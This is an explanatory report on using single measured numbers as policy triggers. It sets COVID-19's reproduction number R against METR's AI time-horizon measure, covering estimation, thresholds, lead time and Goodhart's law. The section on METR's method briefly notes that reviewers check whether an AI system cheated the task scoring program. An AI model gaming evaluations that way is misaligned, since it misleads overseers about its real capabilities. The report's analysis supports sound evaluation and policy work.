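# Using a single measured number to trigger policy: lessons from COVID-19 for AI capability thresholds

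## How a measured number comes to set off a rule

A trigger is a rule that requires a stated action when a measured number reaches a set level. Governments used triggers during the COVID-19 pandemic, tying restrictions to cases per 100,000 people or to the reproduction number R. Legislators and AI companies now want to know when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. They could base a trigger on a number such as the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time.

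A household smoke alarm has all the parts of a trigger. The owner cares about fire, but the device only measures particles in the air. Smoke is therefore a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the decision maker cares about. The threshold is the value at which the trigger fires, in this case the density of smoke that sets off the siren. A smoke alarm can also fail in most of the ways that other triggers can. Burnt toast can set it off. A cable can smoulder inside a wall without enough smoke reaching the alarm. A tenant tired of the noise can take out the battery, which silences the alarm without making the flat any safer.

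### R, incidence and prevalence

R is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1, according to *The R value and growth rate* (UKHSA, 2022), the page where the UK Health Security Agency published its estimates for England. *The story of the R number* (Freeguard, 2024) quotes the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, explaining to a committee of MPs in April 2020 that when R is 2, one person infects two, who infect four, who infect eight.

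The value of R changes as an epidemic goes on. The Royal Society distinguishes R0, the value at the start, when nobody has immunity, from Rt, the value at some later time t. An article in The Conversation put R0 for COVID-19 at just over three, compared with almost 18 for the most contagious measles outbreaks. Restrictions act on Rt. To bring R down to 1, they must prevent roughly 1 − 1/R of transmissions, which is a third when R is 1.5, half when R is 2 and two thirds when R is 3. The threshold of 1 follows from how infections multiply, so no committee had to choose it. George Macdonald, the malaria researcher who defined the basic reproduction rate in 1952, wrote that all disease control aimed to get the rate below one.

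R does not measure the size of an epidemic, so epidemiologists use two other numbers for that. Incidence is the number of new cases in a period, usually per 100,000 people per week. Prevalence is the share of people infected at a given moment. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which ran the UK's infection survey, warned readers not to confuse the two. In a town of 100,000 people with 70 new infections a week, incidence is 70. If each infection lasts ten days, about 100 people are infected at any one time, and prevalence is 0.1%.

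The *R explainer* (2025), an official briefing that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released as evidence, gives the standard example of why R has to be read alongside the number of people infected. R can equal 1 with 1,000 people infected or with 100,000. Both epidemics are stable, but the larger one sends roughly a hundred times as many people to hospital.

### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which METR predicts an AI system will succeed with a given reliability. The usual figure is for 50% reliability, and METR also reports one for 80%. Each figure is based on a task suite, a set of tasks that METR gives to both the AI system and skilled people, whom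 it times.

The hours in a two-hour time horizon describe how hard a task is, measured by how long a person needs to do it. They do not measure how long the system can work alone, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure also does not cover every kind of two-hour job, since the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

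When METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed the measure, the best models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that by November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

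Both numbers are proxies for what the decision maker wants to know. Andrew Engeli, a former deputy director at UKHSA, told Freeguard that R was "one proxy answer" to the question of how many people had Covid. That question was itself a stand-in for others, such as whether hospitals would have beds in three weeks. Similarly, someone drafting an AI rule wants to know about abilities such as whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack or take over much of the work of building its successor. The time a programmer takes to fix a piece of software matters only because the drafter hopes that success on long software tasks goes along with those abilities.

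### Why officials like a single number

A single number is quick to read and easy to publish, and anyone can compare it with last week's figure or a neighbouring region's. *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (Davis, Kingsbury and Merry, 2012) studies how organisations use numbers to compare and rank countries or institutions, and treats this as a way of governing in its own right. A published number also lets citizens check the rule, at least in principle. In a January 2021 survey that Freeguard cites, 88% of British adults had heard of R, but only 42% said they could confidently explain it.

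Angela McLean, who sat on the UK government's epidemic modelling committee and later became the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee that having an agreed value for R saved the country from arguing about it for hours every day. Without one, she said, people might argue for so long "that terrible things happened while we were arguing". The argument still took place, but earlier and among fewer people. Several modelling groups each brought their own estimate to a meeting, where those attending agreed on a range.

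Many scientists thought the UK had come to rely too heavily on the reproduction number, R. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told MPs "we've created a monster". Samir Bhatt of Imperial College London said that reducing a complicated situation to any one number was "fundamentally flawed". The article in The Conversation, written while the UK government was monitoring R as it eased the first lockdown, recommended keeping R as one tool among many and basing no policy on a single modelled number.

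These positions conflict less than they seem to. McLean was defending an agreed measurement, which settles how the epidemic is going and leaves officials free to decide how to respond. A trigger also settles the response in advance. One advantage is that a minister who has published a threshold finds it harder to put off an unpopular decision, and a company that has published one finds it harder to explain why its new model is an exception. But the objection from Bhatt and Woolhouse applies much more strongly to a trigger than to a published estimate, because the rule ignores anything the number leaves out.

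### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fire when it should not (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it should (a missed alarm). Lowering the threshold makes missed alarms less common and false alarms more common.

Suppose a health department looks back over 100 weeks, 20 of which came just before its hospitals ran out of beds. A threshold of 100 cases per 100,000 people would have set off an alarm in 14 of those 20 weeks and in 8 of the other 80, giving six missed alarms and eight false ones. A threshold of 50 would have caught 19 of the 20 bad weeks but set off 30 false alarms. Halving the threshold therefore avoids five missed alarms and adds 22 false ones, which is worthwhile if a missed alarm does more than 4.4 times as much harm as a false one.

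An epidemiologist can supply the counts in this example, but the department also has to compare the 4.4 with a judgement about how bad a full hospital is relative to a closed school, which epidemiology cannot provide. Moving the threshold also cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. To do that, the department needs a more accurate measurement or a proxy more closely tied to the outcome it fears.

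For AI, a false alarm means delaying a harmless model or adding safeguards its users do not need, while a missed alarm means releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. People who write AI rules are worse off than the health department because they have no series of past catastrophes on which to test a proposed threshold. They have to guess how often each error would happen as well as how much harm it would do.

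### Goodhart's law

The tenant who removes the battery illustrates a problem that economists met in the 1970s. Central banks set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far most closely tracked national income. One study at the Bank of England found these statistical relationships good enough to be a useful guide for policy. In 1974, Hacche re-examined them using newer data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. By 1975 many had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had made targets. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure from people who use it for control. By his own account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he meant this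 as a "humorous, throwaway line". The version most people know is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law now covers several distinct failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) set out to separate in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

### Why compare a virus with a computer program

The main reason is exponential growth. Freeguard gives a puzzle about a puddle in a football stadium that doubles in size every day and covers half the ground after ten days. Many people guess that it will take 20 days to cover the whole ground, but the answer is 11. Fliss Bennee, who co-chaired the Welsh Government's technical advisory group, used a faster version with policy-makers, in which the puddle doubles every five seconds. It is still only a puddle for the first few minutes, and she said that by the time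 policy-makers can see the problem, it is too late to prevent much of the harm.

When a quantity grows exponentially, a rule that takes effect at half the dangerous level gives one doubling time of warning, however large the remaining gap looks. According to UKHSA's page, infections in England were growing by 4% to 7% a day in mid-July 2021, which means they were doubling every 10 to 18 days. At 3.6 months per doubling, the time horizon of AI models grows about tenfold in a year. If a legislature took a year to amend a threshold, the time horizon would be about ten times longer by the time it finished.

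Both numbers are also famous, which makes them tempting to write into a rule whether or not they suit the purpose. R0 entered the Oxford English Dictionary in April 2020, and The Times wrote the following January that few numbers could compete with R. METR's chart of time horizons is similarly well known in a smaller field. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, called it the most famous chart in AI and added that it might soon be obsolete. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* described the measure as "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, wrote "You've all seen it" before reanalysing the data behind the chart.

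The comparison has limits. R has a natural threshold at 1, but the definition of the time horizon doesn't mark any value as dangerous. R went up and down, so governments could impose a rule, lift it and try a better one in the next wave, while the time horizon of the best models has only risen. An AI developer, unlike a virus, can read the regulations and has a financial interest in which side of the threshold its model falls on.

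Anyone who has to write such a rule, or to judge one that somebody else has written, faces the same series of steps:

1. Understand the number, including what it leaves out.
2. Choose what to trigger on. AI laws mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Developers' safety policies use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.
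3. Set the threshold, and decide beforehand what would justify changing it.
4. Allow for measurement error, which matters most when the measured value lies close to the threshold.
5. Leave enough time to act, counting the whole lead time from the event that the rule is meant to catch to the moment the response takes effect.
6. Prevent the people under the rule from gaming the number.
7. Decide what the number may settle alone and where other evidence has to come in.

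## What the reproduction number told governments and what it left out

In mid-April 2020, as Germany prepared to start easing its first lockdown, Chancellor Angela Merkel explained the reproduction number, R, to the public. R was then about 1. She said that if each infected person infected 1.1 others, German hospitals would reach the limit of their intensive care beds in October. At 1.2 they would reach it in July, and at 1.3 in June. Medical Xpress' *Each virus-hit person infecting fewer than one other in Germany* (2020) quotes her as saying, "You can see how little margin for error we have." Quartz's *Angela Merkel explains how coronavirus transmission works* reports that she illustrated an R of 1.2 with five infected people, one of whom infects two others while the rest infect one each.

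The months in Merkel's forecast depended on R, on how many people already had the virus, and on how many beds were free. If five days pass between one infection and the next, infections grow roughly 25-fold from their mid-April level by early October at an R of 1.1, by mid-July at 1.2, and by mid-June at 1.3. With ten times as many infections at the start, an R of 1.1 would have filled the beds by early June instead of October.

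Other leaders also made promises about R, according to The Correspondent's *This is the most important number for ending lockdowns*. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said he would not hesitate to bring back stricter measures if it rose above 1, and New Zealand's Jacinda Ardern said that testing, tracing and isolating would keep it below 1. Rutte's promise was close to a trigger, but "stricter measures" was vague. Lothar Wieler, head of Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, thought decisions about easing restrictions should also take into account the share of immune people and the capacity of the health system, the broadcaster BRF reported. His institute's estimate of R was 1.2 when he spoke and 0.7 within days.

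### Johnson's speech and the British alert level

In an address to the nation on 10 May 2020, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, set five tests for easing the lockdown. The last was that no change should push R back above one. TransportXtra reported that he put R between 0.5 and 0.9, "but potentially only just below one". He also announced an alert level, to be run by a new Joint Biosecurity Centre and "determined primarily by R and the number of coronavirus cases", according to the transcript in The Edinburgh Reporter's *Coronavirus the Prime Minister addresses the nation* (2020).

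One of the slides presented this as a sum: COVID alert level = R (rate of infection) + number of infections. About 27 million people saw it, according to Ahuja's *Boris Johnson's Covid-19 threat alert system is a parody of mathematical precision*. An article in The Conversation called the equation nonsense. R barely changes the total. The UK reported 3,877 new cases the next day. Adding an R of 0.9 gives 3,877.9, and adding an R of 3, roughly the value before lockdown, gives 3,880, so a fast-growing epidemic would score almost the same as a shrinking one. Multiplying the two numbers would have made more sense, because current infections times R gives the number of people whom those now infected are expected to infect.

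Another slide showed R on a dial that ended at about 1.67. Freeguard pointed out in *Poor chart rating for the government's coronavirus communications strategy* that R values from before the restrictions, which were 2 to 3, would have been off the dial. Mathematicians and public health experts "watched through their fingers", according to *A guide to R* (2020) in *Nature*.

Johnson (2020) went further the day after the speech, saying in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* that the alert level would in turn "determine the level of social distancing measures in place". He had now described a trigger, but he gave no values of R or case numbers at which the alert level would change.

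The Joint Biosecurity Centre soon drafted criteria based mainly on counts of new infections. On 27 May the government's epidemic modelling committee, SPI-M-O (2020), broadly supported the draft, provided that contact tracing had first worked well for three to four weeks. Some members liked having one simple measure because it would make decisions quick and transparent. Others feared that a "knife edge" threshold would put pressure on decision makers and produce perverse outcomes. The committee noticed that the draft put both 50 and 1,800 confirmed infections a day in the same level. It thought a combined indicator, such as about 2,000 cases a day with a doubling time under ten days, would be easier to operate. It also advised using the criteria to "trigger a discussion about the response, rather than an inflexible action".

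The BBC's *Covid: How does the alert level system work?* reported that by December 2021 the alert level was "separate and independent" from the government's decisions on restrictions, so a change of level no longer required any action.

### How modellers estimate R

Nobody can observe R directly, because most infections happen unseen. Contact tracers could in principle count how many people each patient infects, but in practice they miss many people who have no symptoms. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) adds that effective tracing biases the estimate, because people whom tracers have reached then meet fewer others.

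Modellers therefore work backwards from records of cases, hospital admissions or deaths. One common approach, the Cori method, divides today's new infections by the earlier infections that could have caused them:

R(t) = i(t) / [w(1) × i(t − 1) + w(2) × i(t − 2) + …]

Here i(t) is the number of new infections on day t, and w(s) is the share of transmission that happens s days after a person catches the virus. Suppose a quarter of transmission happens after four days, half after five and a quarter after six. If there were 110 new infections four days ago, 100 five days ago and 90 six days ago, their weighted average is 100. With 130 new infections today, R is 1.3.

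Daily counts fluctuate, so modellers assume that R stays constant over a window of several days. British groups chose windows ranging from 5 to 28 days (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022, *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*). A short window gives an erratic estimate, but a long one can hide a sudden change. Other groups simulated the whole epidemic and adjusted the transmission rate until the simulation matched recorded hospital admissions or deaths.

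Both approaches need an estimate of the generation interval T, the time between one infection and the next. What the records show more directly is the growth rate r, the exponential rate at which new infections rise or fall each day. If every transmission happened exactly T days after infection, new infections would multiply by R every T days. Growth at rate r multiplies them by exp(rT) over the same period, so the two must be equal:

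R = exp(rT)

Real intervals vary from person to person, and the formula depends on how they vary. In the simplest textbook model, where an infected person has the same chance of recovering each day, the formula is R = 1 + rT.

Infections that double every five days have a growth rate, r, of about 0.139 per day. If the time between one infection and the next, T, is fixed at five days, R is 2. If T is fixed at seven days, R is 2.6, and in the textbook model with an average T of five days, R is 1.7. All three values fit the same curve of cases. R alone also doesn't determine how fast infections grow. With an R of 2, infections double every five days if T is fixed at five days, and every year if T is fixed at a year.

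When infections hold steady, the growth rate r is 0 and R is 1, whatever the generation interval T. An error in T therefore changes how far an estimate of R is from 1, but not whether it is above or below 1. This error doesn't matter to a government that only asks whether R is above 1, but it does matter to one deciding how much transmission to prevent. Stopping growth requires preventing half of transmission when R is 2 and 62% when R is 2.6.

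Modellers had no estimate of the generation interval for the UK until July 2020, two months after Johnson's speech, and different groups took their figures from different studies. The interval can also change during an epidemic. If people isolate when they fall ill, they prevent later transmissions, which shortens the average interval.

### How testing and delay distort the estimate

An estimate of R can be accurate even when tests miss most infections, as long as the share they find stays constant. If tests always find one infection in ten, the numerator and denominator of the Cori fraction both shrink tenfold, and the estimate of R is unaffected. A change in that share biases the estimate. Suppose R is exactly 1, but expanded testing raises the share of infections found from 10% in one generation to 13% in the next. Recorded cases rise by 30%, and R appears to be 1.3. The error disappears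 once testing settles at its new level, so it matters most while a country is still expanding its testing.

Britain was expanding testing in the spring of 2020. Research Matters' *Ten reasons to be cautious about using R to support decision making* (2020), published nine days after Johnson's speech, warned that nobody could say how much of a change in case numbers came from the spread of the virus and how much from extra tests. The people tested were also not a random sample. A more sensitive test would affect case numbers in a similar way, and SPI-M-O worried that a fixed threshold for cases would make it harder to adopt one.

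Hospital admissions and deaths depend less on how many tests a country carries out, but they come later. People are admitted to hospital about ten days after infection on average. Pellis and colleagues describe a model from Manchester, Oxford and Lancaster that relied on hospital data and so could not detect any change in transmission from the previous ten days. Deaths occur about three weeks after infection and take time to register, so death data give no information about the previous two weeks. These delays matter because an epidemic can double in less than a week.

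Delays also make an abrupt change in transmission look gradual because, as Vegvari and colleagues explain, people who catch the virus on the same day appear in the records on many different days. Records of severe illness can miss some changes entirely. For example, if a government reopens only schools, the virus may spread among children, few of whom become ill enough to go to hospital.

Modellers at Cambridge and Public Health England tried to get around the delay. They estimated R from deaths, then updated the estimates with data on people's movements and school attendance, assuming that R would change in proportion to contact between people. Pellis and colleagues later checked that assumption and found that in the first wave transmission changed less than the contact data implied, and in the second half of 2020 it changed more.

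### Several models, one published range

Estimating R involved many choices, so different groups arrived at different values. By August 2020 the British government had invited ten groups to contribute, according to the Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020). Differences were at first settled by discussion, which government statisticians later replaced with a statistical method (Maishman, Schaap and colleagues, 2021).

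UKHSA's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate* (2021) sets out the procedure. The statisticians used a random-effects meta-analysis, a way of averaging results that allows for real disagreement between models as well as the uncertainty within each. A standard meta-analysis gives more weight to the estimates with the narrowest intervals, but UKHSA weighted every model equally so as not to penalise groups that reported more uncertainty. It also could not rank the models by accuracy, because nobody observes the true value of R. It then rounded the lower end of the range down and the upper end up to one decimal place, so 0.93 to 1.02 would appear as 0.9 to 1.1.

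*Government publishes latest R number* (2020) gave the official range in mid-May 2020 as 0.7 to 1.0. Johnson had given a range of 0.5 to 0.9 days earlier. The increase could have come from higher transmission or from a larger share of models with higher estimates. Because the mix of models could affect the range, the *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) from EMRG, the group that later reviewed the figures, advised care with week-on-week comparisons. The models' estimates also applied to different dates, since those based on deaths lagged behind those based on cases. From March 2021, the statisticians asked for estimates over time and combined the values for a single date.

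One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre defended combining models because no single model is right and a combination is less likely to be seriously wrong. But in August 2020 the Royal Society judged that the published ranges were too narrow, partly because they took too little account of how much infected people differ in the number of others they infect. UKHSA later scored each range from 0 to 3 for reliability and warned that those scoring 0 or 1 were not "robust enough to inform policy decisions alone".

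In June 2020, officials in Greater Manchester used an estimate from a single model to justify keeping schools closed while schools elsewhere reopened. The Cambridge and Public Health England group had published an R of 1.01 for North West England, the first regional figure made public from any of the committee's models. But the model gave only a 51% probability that R was above 1, which was too weak a basis for the decision on its own. Pellis and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that model, wrote that the decision should also have taken account of prevalence, growth rates and, above all, the number of patients in hospital.

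### Growth and the amount of infection

Even a perfect estimate of R would not have shown the officials in Manchester how many people had the virus. People who read R as a measure of danger can therefore rank two epidemics in the wrong order. For example, they would rank a region with 20 new infections and an R of 1.3 as more dangerous than a region of the same size with 20,000 new infections and an R of 0.9.

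| Generation | New infections, R = 1.3 | New infections, R = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 26 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 34 | 16,200 |
| 3 | 44 | 14,580 |
| 4 | 57 | about 13,100 |

Over the four generations, about 160 people catch the virus in the first region and about 62,000 in the second. A rule that imposed restrictions whenever R was above 1 would restrict only the first region. If neither R changed, the first region would not overtake the second until the 19th generation, about three months away at five days per generation. The first region's health department needs to act, but it has time to trace 57 people. Someone considering a meal in a crowded restaurant should worry far more in the second region.

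A low R is also easy to misread as permission to lift restrictions. R describes transmission under current restrictions, so an R of 0.8 during a lockdown may be a result of the lockdown. Pellis and colleagues separate the effect of restrictions from that of immunity by using the control reproduction number, the value R would have under current restrictions if nobody were immune. In their example, R0 is 4 and restrictions halve it to 2. Once half the population is immune, R falls to 1 and the epidemic stops growing. If the government then lifts the restrictions, R rises to 2. Without restrictions, 75% of people would have to be immune to keep R at 1.

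### What an average hides

A national R is an average over everybody who has the virus, so it can stay below 1 while an epidemic grows in one part of the country. Suppose 9,000 people have the virus in a region where R is 0.8 and 1,000 have it in another where R is 1.5. The national R is 0.87. Total infections fall from 10,000 to 8,700, then 8,010, then 7,983, before rising to 8,749 in the fourth generation. A minister watching the national figure would see infections fall for about two weeks while they more than tripled in the second region.

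UKHSA stopped producing an R for the whole UK in 2021 because it judged values for the four nations and the English regions to be more robust and useful. Estimates for smaller areas can still mislead. Vegvari and colleagues warn that when people mostly infect others who live nearby, standard methods can give an estimate close to 1 even though the virus is spreading fast enough to need much stronger control.

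The average also hides differences between people. R is 1 if everyone infects one other person, and it is also 1 if nine people in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects ten. The second pattern, called superspreading, makes the measured R unstable when there are few cases. With ten cases, there is roughly a one in three chance that nobody is infected next and a one in four chance that the next generation is at least twice as large. The measured R could therefore be 0 or 2 with no change in the virus or in anyone's behaviour. With 10,000 cases, random variation averages out, and the measured R would almost always be between 0.9 and 1.1.

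In early May 2020, as Germany's first wave receded, Merkel announced further reopening and described R as "constantly below one", according to the English text of the German Federal Government's *Further opening*. She also cited the low number of daily infections and the fact that only one district had more than 50 cases per 100,000 people. Within a week, the Robert Koch Institute's estimate of R had been above 1 for three days in a row, including 1.13 on Sunday 10 May and 1.07 on Monday. Cyprus Mail's *Merkel urges prudence as Germany's infection rate remains critical* reports that she responded by asking people to keep their distance.

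A much larger jump came in late June, after an outbreak at the Tönnies meat-processing plant in Gütersloh. The national R rose from just over 1 to 2.88, a figure the institute later revised to 2.17, according to *A guide to R*. By the end of the month, R was below 1 again. The institute explained that one outbreak could have such an effect because infections nationwide were low. A factory outbreak that adds 700 infections raises R from 1 to 2.4 in a country with 500 infections per generation, but only to 1.01 in a country with 50,000.

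If Germany had triggered restrictions at a national R of 1, an outbreak centred on one plant would have put the whole country under them. The Royal Society wrote that August that local outbreaks need not mark the start of a second wave as long as the average R stays below 1, and it recommended targeted measures and contact tracing. Vegvari and colleagues suggest treating each outbreak separately once an epidemic has broken up into local ones. They would also exclude travellers who arrive infected and go straight into effective quarantine, since those cases are not evidence of how easily the virus spreads locally.

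### The case for R and the case against using it alone

R is useful because it shows whether present restrictions are strong enough to bring daily cases down, which a case count alone, such as 4,000 a day, does not show. The restrictions are strong enough if R is below 1. If R is above 1, its distance from 1 shows how much more transmission a government has to prevent.

The alternatives to R are harder to explain. The doubling time approaches infinity as growth slows, then becomes a halving time when cases fall, so it has no convenient threshold. The growth rate r has a threshold at zero, but most people find a rate less intuitive than a count of people. Pellis and colleagues, who make both points, also found that an R above 1 was a reliable sign of rising transmission when restrictions were not changing abruptly.

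Pellis and colleagues prefer the growth rate, r, to the reproduction number, R, for judging how fast an epidemic is moving or whether a recent measure has had a visible effect. Modellers can estimate r from the data with fewer assumptions, and it responds sooner to a change in trend. R is more useful for planning, but only if officials know what each measure would achieve. Some people hoped to give every measure its own share of an "R budget", but Pellis and colleagues call that conceptually flawed because the effects of separate measures do not combine in any simple way.

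Vegvari and colleagues conclude that R's usefulness for decisions depends on the phase of the epidemic. Early on, it indicates how many people would need to be immune to stop the spread, although the first people to catch a virus may not be typical of the population. Once the virus is widespread, R is a good way to track the epidemic and the effect of restrictions. When infections are few and scattered, they recommend also looking at new cases per person, hospital admissions and spare intensive care beds.

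Pellis and colleagues argue that no single number is enough in any phase, and that a government needs at least one measure of how much infection there is and one of how fast it is growing or shrinking. The indicator that SPI-M-O suggested in May 2020, which combined 2,000 cases a day with a doubling time under ten days, would have met that minimum. Such measures can conflict, as they do in the two imaginary regions, and somebody then has to decide which matters more. Pellis and colleagues call this "an open, and to some extent political, problem".

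## What an AI system's time horizon measures and what it leaves out

Epidemiologists had to estimate R without seeing most infections. METR measures time horizons on tasks it sets itself, and it can see whether an AI system completes each one, so its raw results are more reliable than the records behind R. The difficulty is in using those results as evidence about other work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

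METR's method has kept the same form since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it. It starts with a suite of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. The suite behind most of METR's 2026 figures had 228 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). A short task might be to look up a fact, and a longer one to train a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories.

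METR times skilled professionals whom it pays to attempt the tasks. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work from the same instructions as the AI system. METR discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, so it uses an expert's figure for those.

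The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR's reviewers check suspicious successes in case the system cheated the scoring program. For every task METR now has a human time and a record of successes and failures. To these it fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes in minutes, and p is the system's chance of success on tasks of that length. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. α is the logarithm of the odds on a one-minute task. Each doubling of t lowers that logarithm by β, so a larger β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of α and β that best fit the record.

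The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half. The odds are then 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(t) equals α / β. A system with an α of 4 and a β of 0.5 has a time horizon of 2⁸ minutes, or a little over four hours.

### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

The slope β also fixes the 80% horizon. The logarithm of 4 is 1.386, and each halving of the task length adds β, so a task must be 1.386 / β halvings shorter for success to rise from 50% to 80%:

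80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(1.386 / β)

Suppose two systems both have a 50% horizon of two hours, but β is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The 80% horizon is then 46 minutes for the first and 18 minutes for the second. The second system, which has the flatter curve, is less reliable on tasks shorter than two hours but more likely to succeed on longer ones.

The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported METR's time horizons for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Their ratio of about 5.5 corresponds to a β of 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

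The curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model solves more of the very long tasks but does no better on short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and its 80% point can move towards shorter tasks. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, pointed this out in a January 2026 note for METR. Under a rule with an 80% threshold, a company could therefore improve its model on long tasks and get a lower score.

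### The results of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They used new, longer tasks because METR considered its earlier suite unreliable above 16 hours. The best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours took roughly five doublings in 20 months. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, they would have reached only about six hours. Some of the difference could come from the change of tasks.

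METR also tested the models on work that needs judgment, and they did less well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the newest models are getting closer. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

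One likely reason for the difference is how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in much of coding and mathematics. The tasks behind the time horizon also have answers that a program can check, so they test the kind of work on which training has brought the fastest gains. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without such answers to remain hard to establish.

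### What the hours do not mean

Kwa wrote his note because he kept seeing people draw conclusions that the evidence did not support, such as that the time horizon is how long a system can work alone. He describes it as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. Serial labour has to be done in sequence. According to METR, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals the next fault.

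A system can also be too unreliable to take over tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 would fail about a third of one-hour tasks, even though an hour is less than half its horizon. Kwa writes that some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where errors are serious or hard to spot. Extending GPT-5's curve to that success rate gives a task length of just over a minute.

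That last figure deserves little trust. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than one in a hundred. If design mistakes made 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect system would score only 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a system's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone worried about one particular two-hour task therefore learns little from a two-hour horizon, because the system may complete that task every time.

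METR also bases its hours on people who come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of that engineer's work.

Doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work that people can automate. Even if a system needs human help half as often, Kwa expects the remaining failures to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Estimating how much faster research goes from a time horizon would require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking results.

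Researchers can measure that speed-up directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That figure covers only one task, but it is much more relevant than a time horizon to a drafter concerned about faster AI research.

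### Other kinds of work

A system's time horizon depends on the kind of task. When METR applied its method to fields other than software, it found similar exponential trends but very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, which means operating software by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceived images poorly. If the same gap held for a model with a 27-hour horizon in software, its horizon for visual computer use would be between 16 and 40 minutes. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

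In some fields the method hardly works, because the time a person needs for a task does not predict whether an AI system will succeed at it. METR found this for tasks about understanding video. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and others that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success across a broad range of paid work. There is an exception even within software. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs and found that their success did not correlate with the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes. Kwa wrote of this result, "I still don't know why this is."

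*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's formula to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, since they depend on whose times serve as the human baseline, the type of puzzle, and which attempts are available for each model. It also treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape that isn't based on any theory of how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. A different curve produced much the same ranking of models.

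Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In its original paper, METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. It later found that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised for colleagues to use.

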